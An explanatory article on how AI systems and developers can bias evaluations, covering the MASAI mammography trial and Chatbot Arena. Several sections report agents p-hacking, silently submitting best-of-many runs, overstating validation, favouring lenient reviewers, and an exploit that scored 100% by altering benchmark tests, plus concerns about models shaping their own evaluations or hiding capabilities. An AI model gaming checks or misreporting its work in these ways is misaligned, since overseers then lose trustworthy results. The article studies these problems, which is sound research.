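Agents in 2026 still search for favourable results, at least when the instructions invite it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single planned analysis would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the agent with the highest rate 98%. P-hacking can produce such rates without invented data.

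Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on an agent's ability to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which human researchers cannot do. They rerun the agent many times on subsamples of the data. They also run its original analysis on each subsample to find those where it gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one. Then they compare how often the agent chooses that analysis on those subsamples with how often it chooses it overall.

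Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03 and the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when the result looks that good. If there were no real effect, a fixed analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less 3% of the time. Among the cases where the agent chose the analysis, this would happen 6% of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

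The agents differed when they analysed real data. On a well-known dataset about the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis regardless of the result. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's account of its own restraint is therefore weak evidence that it was restrained. The correction assumes that the agent's habits are stable and that nobody rewrote the instructions after seeing the results.

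Selective reporting also occurs in machine-learning research. In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best agents achieved 15% of the human method's gains. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in this test did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents barely disclosed this or didn't mention it, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch corrected for this selection.

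Misleading reporting was the most common type of integrity problem collected in *RIDAR* (2026), with 1,541 of 3,964 findings. One agent had combined several image classifiers and checked how consistently its selection method picked each of them. It then added another classifier without rerunning the check. In its report, it still described the final combination as validated and claimed that the core classifiers had appeared in over 90% of the repetitions, although only one of them had.

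Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Some of these errors may have made the results look better, but careless copying would produce the same pattern, so they are not necessarily a sign of selection. The researchers think that inserting numbers directly from the result files would prevent most of these errors.

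In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, then reviewed the code and logs. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

Yet the same agents favoured a lenient evaluator when the automated tools reviewing their drafts disagreed. According to R&D World, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a model choosing its own grader. But it involved only two projects, and the agents may just have handled conflicting reviews badly.

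### Agents that write their own checks

Many tasks come without an official test, so developers have begun to let agents write verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution passes. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers written by 19 models on 4,993 hidden cases and found that the verifiers tended to be too strict. The cases included correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

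Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. For example, one agent had to write a verifier to check whether another agent had handled a bank customer's request properly. Its list of permitted actions left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had submitted the verifier without confirming that a correct solution would pass.

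These agents had nothing to gain from a lenient verifier. The results might be different if a developer trained a model on the verdicts of its own verifiers, because leniency would then raise the model's reward. Yin and colleagues did not test this.

The software around the model also affects how accurate its verifiers are. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, had the same model write verifiers in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. On a customer-service benchmark, the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the team's own harness, agreement was 0.79. That harness lists the evidence the verifier will have and gives the final state of the database priority over the agent's messages, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

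Even an imperfect check can help an agent decide when to try again. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a small set of judges from public documents before it started work, and it could not change them afterwards. If the first attempt failed, the agent tried once more and kept the first unless the second passed or scored much better.

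Without any human labels, the agent did better than a plain version on two benchmarks, and on one of them it matched methods that used ten expert labels. The second attempt was the only component whose removal lowered the score in every repeat. Strict judges do little damage here because wrongly failing a good attempt usually only adds some work. A version that kept revising its judges during the work did no better.

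Sengupta's self-modifying agents also write their own tests, based on a description of a software bug. The system uses a test only if the unrepaired code fails it, which at least rules out tests that any code would pass. These tests and several other mechanisms together raised the number of bugs fixed, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gain.

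In both studies, the agent used its own checks to guide its work, but official tests that it couldn't see measured the result. This separation matters because an agent that keeps trying until its own check passes will also find the check's mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of bad solutions. On a task that the agent can't solve, five different attempts have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing one that passes. The success rate measured by the agent's check would then rise with the number of attempts, even if the agent solved no more tasks. The official tests avoid this problem because they score only the solution the agent finally submits.

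The agent also must not be able to alter the official test. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three popular programming benchmarks, because the benchmarks' tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. Official tests can also be faulty without any tampering. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official verifiers had faults. In 35 of those tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

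### Models that screen people

A model could also influence its evaluation by helping to choose the human raters. No experiment covered here has tested this, but studies of hiring show how it might happen. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10.

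The screening models broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When the screeners saw only the letter, a candidate gained 0.45 points on average if Gemini 3.5 Flash had written it and lost 0.53 if Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, had. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Even then, in the worst pairing, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote the letter. Measurable features of the writing, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, explained most of the preference.

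Some screeners also favoured their own writing. When the CV was included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. Earlier work on résumés by Xu and colleagues (not the Xu team that studied translation tests) found a stronger effect, with models preferring résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Pagan and colleagues report that this preference gave applicants who used the screener's own model a shortlisting advantage of 23% to 60%.

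Suppose a developer uses its model to screen 200 equally good applicants for rating work. Half used that model to write their résumés and half wrote their own. If 20 of those who wrote their own are shortlisted, those percentages imply that about 25 to 32 of the model's users would be too. The model's users would then make up 55% to 62% of the shortlist instead of half.

This screening could bias the ratings, though that has to be inferred. People who already use a model may like its style or ask it to help them with the rating. If they do neither, the screening would be unfair to applicants but harmless to the evaluation. The developer could avoid this risk by choosing raters based on trial ratings rather than written applications.

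### Choosing judges that agree with a panel

Developers often choose a judge model by how well its scores agree with those of human experts. This can remove a legitimate minority view, even though the method sounds neutral. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam-style questions.

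The three examiners mostly agreed on ten of the answers. They disagreed mainly about three others, which reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. The official marking rules don't specify how to grade such an answer. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the models, 22 gave scores close to the majority's, and three gave scores between the majority's and the third examiner's. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the third examiner, with an average of 2.33, but its scores were not consistently in that examiner's range.

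Choosing judges by their agreement with the examiners' average almost automatically favours the majority view. If three examiners score an answer 7, 7 and 1.5, their average is about 5.2. A judge that scores it 7 is 1.8 points from the average, while one that sides with the minority and scores it 1.5 is 3.7 points away. The developer would keep the first judge and drop the second, even though the rules allow both readings.

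None of the 26 models in this study shared the minority view, so there was no such judge to drop. Similar training may have produced the same preference in all of them. The evidence rests on only three answers and one dissenting examiner. Still, three leading models agreed with one another much more closely (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the examiners did (0.36). A developer could easily mistake that agreement for greater accuracy. Comparing each judge with each examiner separately, instead of with the panel's average, would show which readings the judges had missed.

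## A randomised trial of an AI that decides how many radiologists check a scan

Between April 2021 and December 2022, an AI system in southwest Sweden decided whether one or two radiologists would read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of about 53,000 women. A control group of the same size had the usual two readings. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is a rare case of researchers using randomisation to test a trained system that assigns its own human checkers.

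### How the score set the number of readers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one alone may miss a cancer. Most of these readings find nothing, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI trial, which tested dropping the second reading where it was least likely to matter.

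After a radiographer took the images as usual, the hospital's image archive assigned the woman at random to one of the two groups. Neither she nor the radiographer was told which. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images if the score was 9 or lower, and two read them if it was 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of women at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10. If the program failed to produce a score, the woman had the standard two readings.

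The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the images without them. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of cases, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists always made the final decision, and they could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

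In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram and the program never analysed the images. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so that the best readers would not all end up in one group.

### Verification bias

A test can look more accurate than it is if its result affects how thoroughly people check for the disease, a problem called verification bias.

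Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. An AI gives 80 of them a high score, and a thorough check then finds 90% of their cancers. The other 20 get a low score and a lighter check, which finds half of their cancers.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Missed | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The programme's records then include only the 82 women whose cancer was found, so its detection rate appears to be 100% unless someone later counts the 18 it missed. The AI also looks better than it is, because 72 of the 82 known cancers (88%) had a high score, compared with 80% of all cancers. In MASAI, weighting by selection probability could not correct such records, because women with a score below 10 had no chance of a routine second reading.

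Norwegian data show how much the missing cancers can matter. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* retrospectively applied an AI system to mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The system gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The AI had not influenced who was checked, and the gap arose because cancers that radiologists don't find tend to be hard for a program to find too.

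The same problem can distort a comparison between two versions of a program. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the newer version did so in 44.5% of cases and the older one in 45.0%. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had already found would see a clear improvement and miss that the newer version was no better on interval cancers.

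### Counting cancers that the AI had no part in finding

MASAI dealt with verification bias in two ways. It randomised women before the AI saw their images, so on average the two groups had the same number of cancers to find. It then followed the women for at least two years and counted the interval cancers recorded in the cancer registry. A woman who finds a lump gets a diagnosis regardless of the score the AI gave her. The women didn't know which group they were in, so their group gave them no reason to see a doctor sooner.

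Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers were already highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Many of the others are fast-growing or hard to see, so not every interval cancer is a mistake. Fast-growing and hard-to-see cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear excess of interval cancers in the AI group would mean that the new arrangement was missing more cancers.

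It matters whether women are randomised before or after the AI selects them. In another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, an AI picked out women at high risk despite a clear mammogram. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". That comparison shows that the extra scan helped the women the AI chose, but not how many cancers the AI missed in the women it did not choose, whereas MASAI's comparison includes everyone with a low score.

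The researchers also decided in advance that the arrangement would be acceptable if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, a margin they chose taking the reduced workload into account. A planned safety check after 80,000 women could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in medicine, notes that this difference was not yet statistically significant and that the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

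### The results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers. The interval cancer counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

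| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

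Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result still narrowly passed the test set in advance, which required the upper end of that interval to be below 20%. The trial is therefore good evidence that cutting the second reading for most women did not cause many more missed cancers, but weak evidence that the AI prevented any interval cancers. Some coverage did not make this distinction clear. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", and Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

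The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant, but more than half of it could come from finding cancers that would not have surfaced during the trial. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group 355, although randomisation should have made the true numbers about equal. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance. The rest are probably cancers that were present in both groups, caused no symptoms within the follow-up period, and were found only by the AI-supported readings. If the control group's radiologists had found 65 more such cancers and its interval cancers had stayed at 93, their share would have been 327 out of 420, or 77.9%. That would account for about four of the 6.7 percentage points. Follow-up reduces verification bias but doesn't remove it, because cancers that screening misses are not counted if they cause no symptoms during that period.

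### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Some cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and treating them harms her without helping her. *AI for reading screening mammograms*, which urges caution about the technology, argues that detection rates should no longer be the main outcome in screening studies. Because the purpose of screening is to prevent advanced cancer, it recommends measuring rates of interval cancers and of large or advanced cancers. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers.

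An expert panel took a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The panel thought the extra cancers suggested a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also report no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The AI group had 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the control group.

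The small size of the extra cancers doesn't show that they were dangerous ones caught early, because harmless cancers are small too. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade. Later screenings will provide a better test, because fewer large cancers should turn up in that group if the AI helped radiologists to catch dangerous ones early. Lång told Live Science's *A second set of eyes* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, but MASAI did not establish that this rate fell.

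Good average results can also hide poor performance on one type of cancer. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group. These cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, so the program might tend to score them too low. But the difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the low-scoring explanation.

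### Radiologists who could see the score

The AI set the number of readers and also gave them risk scores and marks showing where to look. Dropping second readings saved work, while the scores and marks probably led to the extra cancers being found, since removing a reader should not by itself reveal more cancers. Confirming this would require a third group in which the AI set the number of readers but they could not see its scores.

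Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. The danger is that a radiologist may check an image with a score of 2 too quickly. The researchers took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores had not introduced a harmful bias, but too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers rather than false alarms. The later count of interval cancers is more reassuring, although it shows only the net effect, so more misses among women with low scores could be offset by fewer among women with high scores.

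Radiologists did not follow the program blindly, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as at the very highest risk. But their habits may have changed during the trial. The increase in cancers found rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance.

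In other studies, the radiologists didn't see the AI's result before giving their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one of these, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that trial changed the number of cancers found by only about 4%. The review advises against averaging this with MASAI's 29%, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

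The radiologists in MASAI also knew which group each scan came from, and two of them were investigators in the trial. One of these two, Lång, knew the interim results while recruitment continued. The radiologists could have tried harder on the AI group's scans without meaning to. However, biopsies or surgical samples confirmed the cancers, and the trial's money came from public and charitable funders who had no say in the design or analysis. The program's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, provided technical support.

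### Other places and other systems

All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Miranda Gómez named these among the trial's limits, and noted that the trial had not assessed cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes. A larger trial of AI-aided screening has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

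MASAI's result also doesn't cover arrangements in which nobody reads the low-risk images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal that could cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Because two people usually read each woman's images, a cut of more than half means that some women's images get no human reading. The estimate comes from past screenings with double reading, and the 2.7% excludes interval cancers.

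The program in MASAI also did not learn from the radiologists whose work it scheduled. Its maker had trained and tested it beforehand on more than 200,000 examinations. Biopsy results identified the cancers, and the data included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Training on the radiologists' verdicts instead could have made the program's errors permanent. In the example of 100 cancers, half of those with low scores would enter the training data as healthy, compared with a tenth of those with high scores. The program would learn to keep giving such images low scores, and they would keep getting the lighter check. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a language model on the verdicts of checkers the model had helped to schedule. MASAI did not test for this problem.

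## How AI developers and leaderboards choose evaluators in practice

Outsiders learn how AI companies arrange their evaluations mostly from the companies' own disclosures and from research on public leaderboards. Unlike MASAI, these sources have no control group. They can show who could have influenced a result and, in a few cases, roughly by how much.

### A model that debugged its own evaluations

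In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The disclosure, in the model's system card (the report published with a new model), does not list the evaluations involved.

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer would reject, could influence the software that measures its capabilities. The company judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it considers its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations.

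The second reason is partly circular, because the lack of evidence came largely from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the model had worked on the software for some of them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days later, added that the model could not have undermined its alignment assessment (the tests for misaligned behaviour), partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it gets weaker as models become more reliable.

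None of these reasons covers honest mistakes. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. Five of those passes are wrong because the scoring software is too lenient, and 10 of the 30 failures are wrong because it is too strict, so the true score is 75. If the engineers ask the model to investigate its failures and it corrects all 10 errors, the score rises to 80. Every correction was right, but nobody looked for the five errors in the model's favour. Human engineers can easily make the same mistake, and the remedy is to check a sample of the passes too.

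Anthropic did recheck some of the passes. In March 2026, an improved system for detecting cheating flagged three more answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and the model's score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test with several agents, it flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked solutions removed, and the agents still solved eight. These corrections are tiny, and nothing links the errors to the model's debugging work, but they show that errors in a model's favour can remain until after its release.

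Critics focused on the wider practice of having Claude evaluate Claude. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi asked how anyone could trust such evaluations. Anthropic had found little bias in tests with transcripts labelled as Claude's, but thezvi replied that a model might recognise Claude's work without a label. Outside testers could have provided a check, but the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of the model. Apollo Research did not reach a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo had too little time to investigate further.

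METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the *Sabotage Risk Report* and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model had other problematic behaviours that nobody had detected.

### Sixteen employees

One of Anthropic's main decisions was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would have triggered additional safety requirements. The model had already reached most of the thresholds on the automated tests, so the scores could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. In the end, none of the 16 believed the model could do it.

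The first answers were less uniform. According to the system card passage thezvi quotes, 11 of the 16 thought such a replacement unlikely even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this view. Each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

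The follow-up may well have cleared up real misunderstandings, but it covered only the answers that pointed towards stricter rules. Some of the other 11 respondents may have misread the question too, so the approach has the same flaw as debugging only a model's failures. thezvi suspected that the conversations reminded people how important it was not to say yes. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose product they were judging. An internal team reviewed the evidence before Anthropic's chief executive and its officer for the policy made the final decision.

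### Claude models that review other Claude models

Anthropic's later system cards describe more evaluation by models, usually by a Claude model other than the one being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.8, the previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed the company's principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 ran some of the interactive tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases.

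Developers have so much text to review that it is hard to avoid relying on models for some of it. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts and used models to summarise more than a million transcripts from training. Its experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

For Opus 5, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal discussions and was asked to compare the draft with them and report anything false, missing or misleading. It found the draft honest overall but identified two main shortfalls. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although early measurements suggested that it can pass on their claims without verifying them. The draft also understated how often, in internal measurements, Opus 5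 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review.

Both omissions were substantive and made Opus 5 look better than the internal evidence did. An outsider with only the finished document could not have found them, just as readers of the antidepressant articles could not see what the FDA's files contained. But the review compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff already knew, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem that none of them had noticed.

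The Opus 5 system card, dated 24 July, rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering all its models and raised its broad risk estimate for high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then, the company was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding and other work.

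The Risk Report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a harmful goal without any sign of it in their written thoughts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that much of the evidence for this comes from evaluations, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them there too. The Risk Report itself concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

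The Risk Report also contains a review by Claude, in which Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training might have made its tests less informative. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could also have requested an outside review but had not.

### Testing snapshots until one passes

Developers who alternate between training and testing run each test on a snapshot, a copy of the model at that stage. In 2025, critics of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 argued that repeating safety tests this way makes a pass less meaningful, because the released model will always be one that passed, whether or not the safety problem is gone.

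A pass is stronger evidence that a model is free of a flaw when retraining is more likely to have removed it. Suppose a test misses a certain flaw in 20% of the snapshots that have it and never fails a snapshot without it. After each failure, the developer retrains the model and tests it again. If each round of retraining has a 50% chance of removing the flaw, 83% of the retrained snapshots that pass will be free of it (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). If the chance is only 10%, the share falls to 36% with the same test.

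A second test that the developer holds back and uses only once would help a lot. If it also misses the flaw 20% of the time, independently of the first, 74% of the models that pass both tests will be sound, up from 36% with the first test alone. This assumes that retraining doesn't teach the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. If it does, both tests will tend to miss the flaw in the same models, and the second will help less.

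Members of the Opus 4 assessment team said the criticism did not describe their process well. They said they had not trained hard against the assessment, much of which was improvised probing rather than a fixed set of questions. If they had used one test heavily to guide training, they gave more weight to others. But they acknowledged that they had not kept any test entirely aside until the end, and one of them agreed that training until the best probing no longer finds a problem would have much the same effect as training against a fixed test.

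Later documents address the problem more directly. The *Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that there was little significant risk of this kind with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examined the question at greater length. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested continuously during post-training but says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations did not use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as its training. This keeps a model from learning the test but doesn't undo the selection, because the developer still sees the results and decides what to train next. thezvi argued similarly about the Risk Report that people who know what they will measure are likely to manage it.

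When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, it often used the score of whichever snapshot did best. Selecting the best score inflates a model's results on a leaderboard, but here it makes the test more cautious because it overstates the danger.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the most detailed outside account of developers choosing among their own results. Chatbot Arena users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and the leaderboard converts their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. This method gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

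*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and felt Arena showed its models to users too rarely. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to look closely at how they reached their numbers.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected random battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 when Arena's separate image leaderboard is included. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer, and Meta's total covers a period when it was about to release its Llama 4 models.

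To measure how much choosing the best variant helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

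The gap between the identical copies is due entirely to chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Keeping the better of two such scores inflates the result by about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 equally good variants inflates it by about 22. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much users liked them, as well as luck.

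Arena also showed some developers' models to users far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Appearing in more battles gives a developer more of the users' prompts, though it doesn't in itself raise a model's score. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Developers can use the prompts to prepare for later battles because some prompts recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

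To test how much this data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
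| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. GPT-4o, rather than Arena's users, judged these answers. ArenaHard's rankings of existing models have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the two might agree less about a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt, so the 112% can't be taken as a gain on the leaderboard itself.

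The way Arena retired models could also distort the rankings. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but the researchers found 205 that it had almost stopped showing to users. Retired models keep scores based on old prompts, even as the mix of prompts changes. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have received little credit for it. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

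In all these cases, people at the developers and at Arena made the choices. The models answered prompts and had no part in deciding which of their scores became public. The developers' influence came from deciding which of several sets of votes would count, not from choosing the voters.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that larger companies build more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. They also objected that the paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% of the leaderboard by their figures. The 8.8% figure they objected to leaves out open-weight models. The paper's separate shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6% of the data, close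 to Arena's number.

The more important dispute is over the size of the advantage. LMArena pointed out that the paper's simulated result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The Decoder quotes the team making a similar point, that it is positive if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

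Both sides are partly right, because picking the variant with the highest score selects for both quality and luck. Any gain from quality is deserved if the developer releases that same variant. The gain from luck shrinks as new votes come in, but slowly if the old votes still count. For example, a score based on 3,000 original votes and 2,000 new ones keeps 60% of the gain from luck.

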